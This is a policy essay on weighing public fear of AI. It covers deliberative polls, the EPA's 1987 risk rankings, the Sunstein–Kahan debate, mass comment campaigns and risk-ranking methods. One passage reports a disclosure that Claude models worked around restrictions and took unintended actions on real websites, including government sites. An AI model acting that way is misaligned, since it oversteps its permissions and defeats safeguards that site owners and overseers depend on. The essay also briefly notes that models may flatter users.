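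Company sponsors have an interest in hearing that people will accept riskier products with the right safeguards. Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said the findings "underscore the importance of our key focus areas". But requiring a person to approve each important action makes an agent less autonomous, which is a drawback for companies that want to sell autonomy. Support for AI also rose in the Norwegian poll, which dealt with public agencies instead of a company's products, so sponsorship is unlikely to explain the general pattern.

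An experiment could measure how much it matters who writes the briefing. Organizers would randomly give half the groups a briefing written by the companies and the other half one written by the companies' critics, with the same questions and experts for both. If the two halves ended up with similar opinions, the choice of writer would matter less than skeptics fear. None of these AI polls appears to have tried this.

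### What a fixed agenda leaves out

Sponsors probably have more influence over the questions than over the answers. The Industry-Wide Forum's guiding questions were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Both assume people will use agents. Meta's 2023 poll had 12 sets of proposals on topics such as whether chatbots should be humanlike and whether people should be allowed to have romantic relationships with them. None was about jobs, copyright or data centers.

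A company has good reason to ask about the decisions it is about to make. But the results don't show that participants cared more about a chatbot's personality than about losing their jobs, because the poll didn't ask them to choose between the two. If participants kept bringing up another subject, as Snohomish County's members did with data centers, the survey would have no question to record it.

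A fixed agenda keeps the most vivid threat from taking over the results, since every proposal gets its own discussion time and its own question. But it may introduce another salience effect, because whoever writes the agenda decides which threats participants spend the day thinking about.

The polls do produce one record of what people raise themselves. Each group writes and ranks questions for the experts, and the platform also saves questions that people began and abandoned. Researchers could count how many of these questions are about subjects missing from the agenda. The count would be better than nothing, but probably too low, because the briefing has already shaped what participants are thinking about.

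### Comparing chatbots with deliberative polls

If deliberative polls show what informed people would think, they could also serve as a test for other influences on opinion. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) used them in *DeliberationBench* to judge whether AI models influence people's political views in a good way. They recruited 4,088 Americans online and measured their opinions before and after a conversation of about ten minutes with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

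Three-quarters of the participants were assigned a policy topic, and the rest talked to the model about travel. The policy topics covered 65 proposals from four earlier American polls, including the US part of Meta's 2023 poll. For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change after a conversation with the average change in the deliberative poll.

Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after conversations with the models. The link did not appear among people who had discussed travel, so it depended on the content of the conversations and not just on contact with a chatbot. Hewitt and colleagues took the match as a sign that the models' influence was broadly desirable.

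The match was only partial. On a ten-point scale, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but didn't shrink after the conversations. The overall spread of opinions fell in the polls but grew slightly after people talked to a model. Hewitt and colleagues suggested that models may tell users what they want to hear more than people with opposing views do, although they didn't test this. Deliberation may not explain all of the fall in spread in the polls, because Goyal and colleagues found that in some polls, including Meta's 2023 poll, controls' answers grew more alike just from taking the survey twice.

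Even a perfect match in direction wouldn't prove that either influence was right. Suppose a briefing on nuclear power left out the cost of storing waste, and the models usually left it out too. Both would make people more favorable to nuclear power than full information would, and their shared omission would look like a success in the comparison. This could easily happen, because the experts who write briefings and the companies that train models draw on much of the same published material.

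A model that did mention the cost of storage might make people less favorable, and it would then fail the test because it had informed them better. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledged that a model could sometimes inform people better than a poll does, and recommended investigating large differences case by case. They also acknowledged that experts must choose what goes into the briefings and that no such choice is free of bias.

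A change of opinion is just as ambiguous when no chatbot is being tested. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), an experiment on preparing people for group discussion, does not treat such a change as good or bad in itself, because it could come from careful thought or from steering. The same applies to the Norwegians who became more willing to let AI help decide on parole. Whether their new opinion was better than their old one depends on how accurately and fairly the software judged prisoners, which no survey of the public can measure.

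## When public fear is a mistake and when it is evidence

A change of opinion after discussion doesn't prove that the earlier opinion was wrong. To call a fear mistaken, one has to compare it with something. In 1987, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could compare the public's ranking of environmental problems with its experts' ranking, which was based on the harm the problems did. The two differed sharply, in part because of mistakes about risk and in part because people cared about things the experts hadn't measured.

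### How experts and the public ranked environmental risks

Lee Thomas, the head of the EPA, asked about 75 of its managers and experts to compare 31 environmental problems. They assessed each problem's risk of causing cancer, other illness, ecological damage and losses such as damage to materials, but didn't combine these into one score. In EPA Journal's *Environmental Risk* (1987), Frederick Allen, a member of the group, compared its results with Roper Organization polls taken between 1984 and 1986.

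| Problem | Public's ranking, out of 15 | EPA experts' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical waste disposal | High (1st) | Medium to low |
| Chemical plant accidents | High (3rd) | Medium to low |
| Outdoor air pollution | High (4th) | High to medium |
| Pesticides on food | Medium (7th) | High to medium |
| Indoor air pollution | Low (10th) | High for health |
| Chemicals in consumer products | Low (11th) | High for health |
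| Global warming | Low (15th) | Low for health, high for ecological and other damage |

The EPA's actual priorities and legal powers were closer to the public's ranking than to the experts'.

The public lacked much of the information the experts had, although some of the findings had surprised all the experts too. But ignorance doesn't easily explain the fear of chemical waste. Seventy-six percent of the people Roper interviewed called its disposal a "most serious" problem, while only 16 percent thought toxic waste was close enough to their homes to threaten their own health. So at least 60 percent called the problem "most serious" without feeling personally in danger. The experts ranked it lower because few people lived near the sites, and most of the public apparently knew that already.

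Allen concluded that the two groups had answered "somewhat different questions". The experts had estimated total harm to the country and left out whether people had accepted a risk, could control it or were used to it.

The experts had also judged each problem with existing controls in place. If a law had made a danger small, the danger ranked low partly because the law was working. A fear that leads to a good rule can therefore look exaggerated a few years later.

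Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into homes from the ground, is a better example of a mistake. Peter Sandman, a researcher on risk communication, wrote in the same issue that radon almost certainly killed more Americans each year than all the toxic waste sites in the federal cleanup program combined. Yet millions of people who worried about waste had not tested their homes for radon. *Comparing perceptions of risk* reprints polls from March 1990 in which 66 percent of Americans called hazardous waste sites a very serious problem and 17 percent said the same of radon.

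The public feared global warming too little. Allen thought people ranked it last because it was unfamiliar, had no single culprit and lay in a future they found hard to imagine. He expected concern to rise as they learned more, and by 1990, 48 percent called it very serious.

### What death counts leave out

Sandman proposed calling a risk's expected deaths its "hazard" and everything else that upsets people about it "outrage". He compared two dangers. One kills 50 anonymous people a year across the country. The other has a one-in-ten chance of wiping out a neighborhood of 5,000 people at some point in the next decade:

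0.1 × 5,000 = 500 expected deaths in ten years, or 50 a year

Someone can find the second danger worse without making an arithmetic error. They may object that one neighborhood carries the whole risk, or think that losing an entire community is worse than losing the same number of people in different places.

Paul Slovic had defended lay judgment on similar grounds. He thought that dread reflects concerns about consent, control and fairness, and that these concerns give ordinary people a richer idea of risk than most experts have.

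But Sandman also counted memorability as a source of outrage, and it doesn't belong with consent and fairness. People whom a company has exposed to a chemical without asking have a legitimate complaint even if the chemical rarely hurts anyone. Someone who vividly remembers the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, which killed thousands, knows that such disasters happen but not how often. Slovic's argument justifies giving weight to consent, fairness and control, but not giving a risk extra weight because it is easy to picture.

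Milton Russell, who had just left a senior post at the EPA, accepted that the public might choose priorities that left it poorer and sicker than the experts' would. He wrote in EPA Journal that the Constitution gave it that right. But he said that to choose wisely, people needed to know how large the experts thought each risk was, what they would have to give up to reduce it, and how certain and unbiased the estimates were.

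### Sunstein's case for experts

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein argued that a democratic government should respond to people's values but not to their blunders. He wanted expert agencies, protected from political pressure, to check fear with cost-benefit analysis. He argued that this respects the public, because people would disown a demand based on a mistake if they had time to think it through.

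Cost-benefit analysis multiplies the number of deaths a rule would prevent by a value for each one. Analysts get that value largely from what people accept or pay in exchange for small changes in risk. Suppose workers will take an extra 1-in-100,000 chance of death for $100 a year. Then the value of preventing one death is

$100 ÷ 0.00001 = $10 million

Some of these figures come from surveys, which can show the same probability neglect that the method is supposed to correct. In the arsenic experiment that Sunstein cited, a tenfold difference in risk barely changed what people offered to pay. If people will pay $100 to remove either a 1-in-100,000 risk or a 1-in-10,000 risk, the implied value of a life is $10 million in the first case and $1 million in the second.

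Sunstein also doubted that officials could calm people by explaining that a risk is small, since even reassurance draws attention to the danger. He thought the best approach might be "simply to discuss something else and to let time do the rest". This could work for an unfounded scare. But if the fear turned out to be justified, an official who changed the subject would miss the public's warning and lose its trust.

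### Kahan's case that fear expresses values

Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) responded to Sunstein's book in *Fear of Democracy*. They argued that people form views of a risk that fit their picture of a good society, and called this tendency cultural cognition. For example, people who distrust big business are likely to think industrial pollution is dangerous, while those who resent regulation are likely to think it is safe. Experts who overrule such views may correct a factual error, but they also overrule a judgment about how people should live.

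Kahan argued in *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation* that fear can express a person's values. He drew on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who describes emotions as judgments of value. In his example, part of what troubles some people about nuclear power is leaving permanently toxic waste to future generations. An estimate of how likely those generations are to solve the problem doesn't answer that objection. Scientists know more than the public about the size of a risk, but Kahan argued that they have no special insight into the values a law should express.

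He and his colleagues tested the idea by asking people about nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small materials. About 80 percent had heard little or nothing about it, but nearly 90 percent had an opinion on whether its risks outweighed its benefits. Emotion mattered more among people who already knew something about the technology, and among those who were given information before being asked. It should have mattered less in both groups if emotion merely fills in for missing knowledge.

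Kahan didn't consider the result conclusive. It counts against the idea that people rely on feelings only when they lack facts, but it doesn't show that the feelings of informed people are sound, because those people may have used the facts to defend their first reaction.

A later experiment, which the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016) traces to this dispute, suggests that people do that. Participants interpreted a small table of invented results. When the table was about a skin cream, fewer than half got the answer right, and people who were good with numbers did better. When it was about gun control, being good with numbers helped much more if the right answer suited a person's politics.

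Sunstein replied that cultural cognition was one more source of error, not an alternative explanation. People can form false beliefs by copying the views of those around them and by letting their moral commitments affect how they read the facts. In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) answered that a genuine commitment to democracy rules out simply dismissing popular views of risk as failures of reasoning. But they conceded that they had overstated their position if they had seemed to want governments to respect every such belief, however wrong about the facts.

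That concession leaves the two sides closer than their titles suggest. Both would reject a demand that rests entirely on a false belief and respect one based on a value. They disagree about how often experts can separate false beliefs from values, and Kahan's experiments are good evidence that doing so is hard.

Kahan also suggested that the best defense of Sunstein's program might be that the language of costs and benefits lets people settle a dispute without fighting over whose way of life the law endorses (*Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein*, Balkinization, 2005). This could matter for AI if the subject becomes more partisan. For now, cultural conflict can explain only part of Americans' worry, since majorities of both parties told AP-NORC in September 2026 that AI was developing too fast.

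### Roeser on emotion and moral insight

The philosopher Sabine Roeser goes further than Slovic in defending fear. Roeser (2019) argues that emotions such as sympathy, fear and indignation are an indispensable source of ethical insight because they point to what is morally important about a technology. She accepts that emotions can lead to probability neglect, and says science and statistics must therefore inform them. But she also warns of an opposite error, "complexity neglect", in which people decide about a risk without the moral considerations that emotions reveal.

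*Emotions should be in the heart of complex political debates*, published in Psyche, uses the example of a power plant. Total deaths per unit of electricity don't show who gets the plant's power and who lives beside it. Roeser and Steinert want universities, companies and policymakers to consider emotions and values when developing risky technologies, and argue that this could help overcome stalemates.

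Jessica Brown, the background actor who found it frightening when a film crew scanned her, fits Roeser's account well. Her unease raised a question about consent that would matter even if no studio ever misused a scan. But emotion may not be necessary for noticing the problem, since a lawyer could read the same contract without feeling anything and see that it didn't mention consent. Fear can prompt someone to look for a wrong without establishing that there is one.

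### When nobody knows the odds

Sunstein's distinction between values and blunders works best when someone knows the facts. The EPA's experts had some data on most of the problems they ranked, but human extinction caused by AI has no accident record, and experts disagree about how likely it is.

A simple version of cost-benefit analysis shows how much that disagreement matters. A rule is worth its cost when

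*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability of a disaster, *r* is the share of that probability the rule would remove, *L* is the loss if the disaster happens and *C* is the cost of the rule. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion, and a rule costing $5 billion would halve its probability. The rule is worthwhile if the probability is above 1 percent. If one expert says 5 percent and another says 0.1 percent, the first should support the rule and the second should oppose it. No technical procedure can settle which estimate a government should act on when both fit the evidence.

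People can want this rule without believing that disaster is likely. They have a good reason to support it whether they put the chance at 2 percent or 60 percent.

However, the lack of an accident record doesn't make fear evidence of danger. If people are afraid only because others are, we learn nothing more about the danger by counting them. The history of global warming also suggests that people can pay too little attention to an unprecedented risk because nobody remembers an example.

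New events can justify more concern. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

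This disclosure came after the September polls, so it can't have caused the worry they recorded, but it is relevant to whether that worry was reasonable. A person who read it and became more worried about losing control of AI was responding to evidence, as the company had done. The same incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction, because a model that gets around a restriction on a website is very different from one that nobody can stop.

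### Who gains from fear, and who gains from dismissing it

People who call the public irrational sometimes have a stake in the rules the public wants. According to a note by LSU Law, people who wanted every environmental rule to pass a cost-benefit test later used the EPA's comparison as a "cudgel". Companies that prefer weaker AI rules could use the same argument. *Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones* (2026), an essay by a technology founder who supports regulation, reports 3,570 registered federal AI lobbyists and a $125 million political fund aligned with OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It also reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to a group opposing that fund, so AI companies don't all want the same thing.

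Campaigners have interests too. The essay recommends building public pressure around the harms that make people act. It relies on a trial by the Social Change Lab, in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

The index measures how well a subject mobilizes people, which may have little to do with how dangerous it is. If campaigners choose subjects by such scores, the number of letters about water use by data centers will partly reflect the campaigners' strategy. According to the essay, whipping up anger is dangerous because it can lead to "the indefensible", and experts should write the actual rules.

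A person's interest in the outcome is a reason to check their claim more carefully, but it doesn't make the claim false. A lobbyist who says a feared harm is rare may be right, and so may a campaigner who says it is common. The check has to include what each side leaves out. For example, a company might mention only that an accident is unlikely, while a campaigner might mention only how terrible it would be.

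### Should public anxiety guide AI policy?

Anton Leicht and Kris Rose disagree about what happens when AI becomes a major political issue. Leicht, in *Seductive Salience*, argues that policy will become volatile and detached from the merits. Once people are thinking about AI and jobs, for instance, they will blame AI for unemployment whatever its cause. AI's benefits will be hard to notice because they are spread across the economy, and some serious risks, such as misuse in biology, may stay hidden until something goes wrong. Politicians will then tie AI to whatever they were already campaigning about.

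Rose says public concern can be a "roadmap" that helps officials find problems and decide which to tackle first. He thinks people will accept a technology's tradeoffs more readily if they helped shape it. He also says that channeling anxiety into AI's development would increase adoption, which would benefit companies that sell AI. Rose discloses that he works on AI at IBM, though he writes in a personal capacity.

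Leicht's warning fits some of the earlier cases. He observes that high salience makes it easier to stop a proposal than to produce precise rules, because people can oppose a proposal together without agreeing on a replacement. British creators, for example, helped stop a copyright exception but didn't get the licensing and transparency rules most of them wanted.

Leicht's remedy is harder to accept. He wants policies that require precision, such as rules for the most advanced models, kept away from public attention while officials and interest groups work out compromises. He even suggests that political donors on both sides coordinate to discourage politicians from raising such issues. He admits that the democratic objection troubles him, but answers that elected representatives are entitled to try to find a solution first and let voters judge it afterward.

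That would be a good answer if everyone had similar influence over quiet negotiations. *Money wins quiet fights* cites a study of nearly 1,800 American policy questions, which found that average citizens' preferences had almost no independent effect on what the government did. Keeping an issue quiet protects it from public moods but leaves it to the people already negotiating. The AI Action Plan was closer to companies' comments than to individuals', which is consistent with this concern.

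Rose's roadmap has a different problem, which is that the public is anxious about several subjects at once. Officials would focus on copyright if they followed comments to the White House, on jobs and human control if they followed American polls, and on the environment if they followed the British index. Someone has to decide which of these to follow. His division of labor is still useful if officials treat anxiety as a reason to investigate a subject. Worry about jobs can put help for displaced workers on a legislature's agenda, but it can't show whether a tax on AI use would pay for that help better than a general corporate tax.

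### Four tests for a public fear

**Does the concern survive accurate information?** Reading the 2023 actors' contract should have removed Matthew Modine's fear that studios could reuse a scan however they liked, but not his worry about actors too poor to refuse a scan. However, the gun-control experiment shows that people can also keep a belief because they reject the facts. A fair test would ask people to explain the relevant facts in their own words before asking whether they still want the rule.

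A pollster could test whether public fear responds to probability by telling half of a random sample that a system fails once in a hundred uses and the other half that it fails once in a million, then comparing how many in each half want to ban it. If the shares were the same, people might be neglecting probability, or they might find both risks intolerable. Asking how rare the failure would have to be before they stopped wanting a ban would help distinguish these explanations. The Snohomish County members who argued over error limits of 5 and 15 percent had already begun to answer that question.

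The test doesn't suit every objection. An actor who objects to a studio copying her face without permission needn't change her mind when she learns that studios rarely misuse such copies, because her complaint is about permission.

**Does the speaker name a harm to their own interests or rights?** If so, they may know things that officials don't, as the British creators did about licensing. They also have a reason to exaggerate, so officials should ask for details they can check, such as a lost contract or a copied picture. A fear that fails this test may still be justified. In the 1980s, few Americans could have named anything global warming had done to them, and the people with the most at stake were too young to answer a poll or not yet born.

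**Would people apply the same standard to less salient risks?** Kahan describes patients who fear catching HIV from an infected surgeon but calmly accept many larger risks of the operation. He suggests that their fear partly expresses disapproval of the people they associate with AIDS. In his view, the values behind an emotion can be right or wrong, so the law shouldn't necessarily follow a fear just because it expresses a value.

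The comparison is easy to make for many uses of AI. A resident who would ban software from emergency calls because it might miss a heart attack should also ask how often tired human operators miss one. Companies and officials who dismiss a feared disaster as speculative should be equally skeptical of a forecast that AI will cure diseases, if the evidence for it is no better.

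## Ways to correct for vividness without discarding concerns

Officials can correct much of the imbalance in public input before deciding whether anyone's fear is justified. The right remedy depends on the cause. A random sample corrects for self-selection but not for a badly worded question, and a better briefing won't help much if the participants weren't typical of the public. Each remedy can also remove legitimate concerns along with the distortion, usually ones that few people hold or that the organizers didn't think of.

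### A random sample beside the open call

An open call attracts the people with the most at stake, which is a good reason to keep it. A government can also ask a random sample of the population the same questions and publish the two sets of answers side by side. It shouldn't merge them, because the answers from 10,000 volunteers would outweigh those from 1,000 randomly chosen people.

The sample also supplies a figure that a docket lacks, the share of the population that holds a concern. If a fraction *s* of the docket and a fraction *p* of the sample raise the concern, then people who hold it were this many times as likely to comment as everyone else:

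[*s* / (1 − *s*)] ÷ [*p* / (1 − *p*)]

Suppose 88 percent of the comments are about copyright, but only 20 percent of the sample raises it. The odds are 7.33 (88 ÷ 12) in the comments and 0.25 (20 ÷ 80) in the sample, a ratio of about 29. Officials would then know that the docket was lopsided mostly because of who chose to comment.

Publicizing a consultation is a poor substitute for a representative sample of the public. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno recommend that governments advertise consultations widely, with help from trusted voices such as celebrities. That would reach people who never read official notices. But a famous musician will mostly bring in people who care about music, and ten times as many comments can be just as unrepresentative.

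Random samples often miss small groups. SAG-AFTRA's 160,000 members are about one in every 2,100 US residents, so a random sample of 1,000 people would more likely than not include none of them. A government that relied on that sample alone would hear almost nothing from the people whose faces studios scan. It could draw a second sample from the affected group, such as from a union's membership list, and report those answers separately. This would also show whether the actors who write in are typical.

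People can also ignore an invitation, as nearly all the Norwegians selected for the deliberative experiment did, so organizers should publish the response rate with the results.

### Grouping the copies

Officials can handle organized comment campaigns by grouping template responses. Software finds identical and nearly identical comments. Officials then publish one copy of each text, with the number of people who sent it, the organization that wrote it and anything the senders added, and answer its argument once.

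In 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, issued recommendations on mass comments, computer-generated comments and comments sent in someone else's name. Danielle Schulkin, one of its attorneys, described them in *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (The Regulatory Review, 2021). The recommendations cover tools that screen out bots and detect duplicates, and encourage agencies to explain how they handle such comments and what kinds of public input would help them most.

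The Conference did not settle how valuable mass campaigns are. Some participants wanted agencies to discourage them because they add work but little information. Others argued that they can reveal public values or help an agency predict whether people will comply with a rule.

The law professor Michael Herz argues in The Regulatory Review's *Mass Comments' Opportunity Costs* (2021) that 50,000 identical submissions usually add nothing beyond what one would. Nina Mendelson, who works in the same field, disagrees in Center for Progressive Reform's *Democracy, Rulemaking, and Outpourings of Comments*, pointing out that many rules depend on values and that the law invites "views" as well as data. Companies pay professionals to draft their comments, so she sees no reason to dismiss individuals for borrowing a campaign's words.

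Neither of them wants agencies to treat comments as votes. Mendelson's position is more useful for AI, where many objections are about consent and fairness. An agency can learn from a campaign that an objection exists and that many people will put their names to it, without inferring how many others agree.

Mendelson (2013), in *Should Mass Comments Count?*, also suggested modest reforms. Agencies would reply briefly to mass comments, stop one person from filing the same text repeatedly and disclose who sponsors the websites that collect comments. Disclosure would help with the worst abuses. New York's attorney general found that the broadband industry had paid for millions of comments opposing net neutrality, according to Free Press' *Pro Democracy Groups and Leaders Urge Federal Agencies Not to Silence Public*. Free Press and its allies worried that the Conference's draft advice would lead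 agencies to treat genuine campaigns as a nuisance too.

Discounting campaigns would affect public interest groups more than companies. *Political Information in Bureaucratic Policymaking* matched comments to campaigns using software similar to plagiarism detectors, and found that 100 organizations had mobilized over 80 percent of 48 million comments on proposed federal rules. A few public interest groups, which were trying to draw more people into a dispute, mobilized most of them. An agency that ignored campaigns would lose much of what these groups contribute, while a company's lawyers could still submit individual comments.

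Grouping can also discard details. Tran and colleagues treated comments in the same docket as duplicates if their text-similarity score was above 0.90. Their example is a pair of letters, one from an animation artist and the other from a small-business owner. Both said they had supported their families "until recently". Szymczak, the illustrator who wrote to the White House, used the same phrase, so his letter may have come from the same template.

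If so, he still chose to send it, and what he added about his own business is the part an official could check. Software that kept one copy and deleted the rest would lose that addition.

### Weighing evidence instead of volume

Once officials have grouped the copies, they can list each distinct argument and judge it by the evidence behind it. Tran and colleagues extracted the citations from the 2,664 comments they had kept and found that judging arguments by their evidence did not favor companies, even though companies have the money to do research.

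| Who commented | Sources cited, compared with a business comment of the same length |
|---|---|
| Individuals | 38% fewer |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 times as many |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times as many |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 times as many |
| Universities | 2.4 times as many |

Companies mostly cited websites, but their trade associations cited more legal and government sources, so an industry could be well represented even if its members' comments were poorly sourced.

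A long list of references doesn't make a good argument, however, and the researchers did not examine what commenters cited each source to prove. Some commenters also relied heavily on their own work. Thirty-eight of them made 55 percent of all citations by commenters to their own organizations.

Giving more weight to comments with citations would disadvantage individuals most, because they cited the least, even with the shortest comments left out. An illustrator who has lost three clients to image generators has relevant evidence but probably nothing to cite. A better comment form would ask what happened to her, when, and whether she has a contract or an email that documents it. It could also ask separately what she thinks the rule should protect, since research can't settle questions of values such as whether a studio should need an actor's consent.

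### Separate ballots and open questions

Format effects are the easiest kind of skew to prevent, because the organizer writes the questions. A union could hold a separate vote on AI, as Equity did on scanning.

Splitting a contract has drawbacks, though. Employers may have offered the raises in return for weaker limits on AI, and they would withdraw the offer if members could accept one and reject the other. Packages can also protect small groups. If background actors are the only ones who gain from a rule on scanning crowds, other members might vote it down on its own but accept it as part of a good deal.

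A union can avoid both problems by keeping a single binding vote and adding an advisory question about which terms members liked least. The answers would not change the contract, but negotiators could use them to decide what to work on next time.

Pollsters should ask people what worries them about AI, and record the answers in their own words, before showing them a list of harms. A serious but unfamiliar danger, such as AI help with designing a pathogen, may barely appear in the first set of answers, but the list gives people a chance to consider it. Publishing both sets of answers would show which concerns people raised themselves and which they recognized only when prompted.

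### Making people choose

Rating scales let people call everything serious. In NC State ERM Initiative's *A Simpler Way to Assess Risks* (2025), Bonnie Hancock, a professor of management practice, says that when organizations ask people to score 30 to 50 risks for likelihood and impact, the scores often bunch in the middle. She bases this on her own observation, not an experiment, but answers in the polls on AI bunched similarly at the top of the scale. She recommends forced ranking, in which people have to put some risks above others.

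Suppose a pollster asks 100 people about five harms from AI, and all 100 call all five "very serious". The pollster then asks each person which harm is the most urgent and which is the least. For each harm, the pollster subtracts the number of people who chose it as least urgent from the number who chose it as most urgent.

| Harm | "Very serious" | Most urgent | Least urgent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
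| Job losses | 100 | 34 | 8 | +26 |
| Fraud with cloned voices | 100 | 24 | 6 | +18 |
| Loss of human control | 100 | 26 | 38 | −12 |
| Biased decisions | 100 | 6 | 20 | −14 |
| Use of creative work without permission | 100 | 10 | 28 | −18 |

Two short questions produced a ranking when the ratings had not. Trippenbach and colleagues used the same kind of choice to compare messages about AI.

Subtracting loses some information. Loss of control and biased decisions have nearly the same score, but 26 people think loss of control is the most urgent of the five and 38 think it is the least, while few people chose bias as either. A legislator would want to know that people are divided about loss of control and lukewarm about bias, so the pollster should publish both counts as well as the difference.

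A low rank can also make a concern look trivial. Everyone in the example called the use of creative work very serious, and the ten people who put it first may include everyone in the sample who makes a living from such work. The government also doesn't always have to choose between harms. It can act on both fraud and copyright, for example, if a different agency handles each.

### An early trial with 1,000 Americans

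The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes a forced-choice exercise that the nonprofit ran in June 2023 with 1,000 people who matched the American population by age, gender, income and region. Participants saw two statements at a time about what would make AI safe for the public and picked the one they preferred. They could also add statements for others to vote on. Software ranked the statements by how often each one won.

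The final pool had 136 statements, 92 from the organizers and 44 from participants. Participants wrote all five of the statements that people liked best, which would happen only about three times in a thousand if authorship made no difference. A list closed to participants' statements would have missed all five.

The winning statement was about making sure people fully understand AI, with a warning against relying on something they don't understand. Another of the top five was that AI should help people and not hurt them. A statement that broad can beat almost anything, so the participants' statements may have done well partly because they were general. The same problem affects the project's conclusion that people cared more about good governance than about any particular risk. Someone choosing between "sufficient regulations" and protection from one harm may pick regulations because they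 would cover the harm too.

Pairwise voting stops people from rating everything highly, but it can't make vague statements precise. Organizers could group statements by how specific they are and have people compare only those within the same group.

The moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and statements they couldn't act on. One statement they couldn't act on was that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". OpenAI had agreed to consider the results but was very unlikely to do what this statement called for. After it was removed, nobody could vote for it, so the results can't show how many people agreed with it.

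### Information about likelihood

None of these methods corrects a mistaken belief about risk. A representative sample can be wrong, and people's rankings of harms can reflect a film they saw recently.

Better information might correct such mistakes. A briefing on AI in emergency calls could state how many of every 100,000 calls the software mishandles and how many human operators do. It could also give the lowest and highest credible estimates, say who made them and note what nobody has measured. The deliberative polls on AI haven't isolated how much a briefing helps.

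Mendelson describes how an agency responded to fear with information. During the Clinton administration, the Department of Transportation received many comments from people who wanted to switch off their airbags. Their fears were largely unfounded. The department held focus groups and concluded that a public information campaign would do more for safety than allowing widespread deactivation.

That was a sensible way to treat a factual error, but the commenters had also objected on grounds of personal liberty. The department couldn't answer that objection by correcting their accident statistics. It also had to decide whether drivers should be free to take the risk.

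Giving numbers for some harms can also lead readers to overlook harms that have none. A reader who sees "1 in 100,000" beside one harm and a blank beside another may assume the second harm is negligible. Many harms from new technologies have no estimate, so the briefing should distinguish between a harm that researchers have found to be rare and one that nobody has studied.

### The Carnegie Mellon method for ranking risks

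Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a more structured way to combine expert information with public values. *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)* (Florig, Morgan and colleagues, 2001) presents it as a way to gather public input on which risks a government should address first. Experts describe the risks, and ordinary people rank them. The method usually has six steps.

1. Experts decide which risks to compare and choose the attributes that matter, such as expected deaths, the worst plausible event, and how much control people have over their exposure.
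2. They write a short summary sheet on each risk in a standard format, with a range for every uncertain number.
3. Participants read the sheets on their own and rank the risks by overall concern.
4. They say how much each attribute matters to them, and the organizers work out the ranking that these answers imply. Participants compare it with their own ranking and think about any differences.
5. The group discusses the risks and ranks them together.
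6. Each person privately makes a final ranking and is free to disagree with the group.

The fourth step does the most to correct for vividness. Suppose a participant gives 60 percent of the weight to how many people a harm affects and 40 percent to whether those people agreed to the risk. On scales from 0 to 10, where higher means worse, deepfakes of celebrities score 3 on the first criterion and 9 on the second, while errors in benefit payments score 8 and 6.

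Deepfakes: 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 9 = 5.4

Benefit errors: 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 6 = 7.2

If she had put deepfakes first and the calculation does not, she may realize that they were simply easier to picture. Or she may decide that the calculation leaves out something she cares about, such as humiliation, and keep her ranking. The method allows either response. EPA's *Continued Development of Methods for Characterizing and Ranking Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks* describes the two procedures as different ways of framing the problem that together help people reach their best-considered judgment.

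*A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (Morgan, DeKay and colleagues, 2001) reports a test in which 218 risk managers ranked 22 health and safety risks at a fictitious middle school. Their overall rankings agreed reasonably well with those implied by the risks' attributes. This suggests the participants were fairly consistent, but their rankings could still be wrong. Risk managers are also more used to this kind of exercise than the public is.

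A later test used members of the public and much more frightening subjects. In autumn 2012, 26 people in Pittsburgh and Santa Monica ranked ten hazards to the United States in workshops of five to six hours. On average, their final rankings put pandemic flu, hurricanes, earthquakes and tornadoes above every kind of terrorism. That order roughly matched expected deaths, whereas rankings based on dread alone would probably have put terrorism higher.

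Hurricane Sandy struck between the first and second workshops, so the researchers could look for the availability heuristic. They found no statistically significant increase in concern about hurricanes. But the three groups, in order, ranked hurricanes fourth, third and second, and with so few people the test could easily have missed a real effect.

*Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019) compared rankings from the method with those from a nationally representative survey and found that the method's rankings were better informed and showed less evidence of bias. The two approaches differed in many ways, including how much time people spent, so the comparison doesn't show which part of the method helped.

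A terrorist nuclear explosion was the hazard that most resembled an AI catastrophe. It had the widest range of estimates, and the groups ranked it third, first and sixth. Participants disagreed about whether such an attack was likely at all. A summary sheet on human extinction from AI would have an even wider range of estimates, and the method probably couldn't produce agreement about the risk. But the method could at least show whether people disagreed about the odds or about how much weight to give an unlikely disaster.

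Experts have a lot of power in this method because participants can't rank a risk that isn't on the list. The choice of attributes matters as much. If the sheets cover deaths and money but not consent, an actor's complaint about a scan will look like a minor financial matter. Organizers could ask members of the public to suggest risks and attributes before the experts write the sheets, and keep a record of the suggestions they reject.

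### What AI summaries can leave out

Officials can lose minority views when they summarize responses, even from a well-designed consultation. A language model that summarizes thousands of comments usually sorts them into themes and writes a sentence or two about each. If 3 percent of people reject the whole idea of a consultation, the model may leave their theme out because it is so small. Or it may merge their theme into a larger one, so that "I don't trust the government to oversee this" becomes "respondents want strong oversight".

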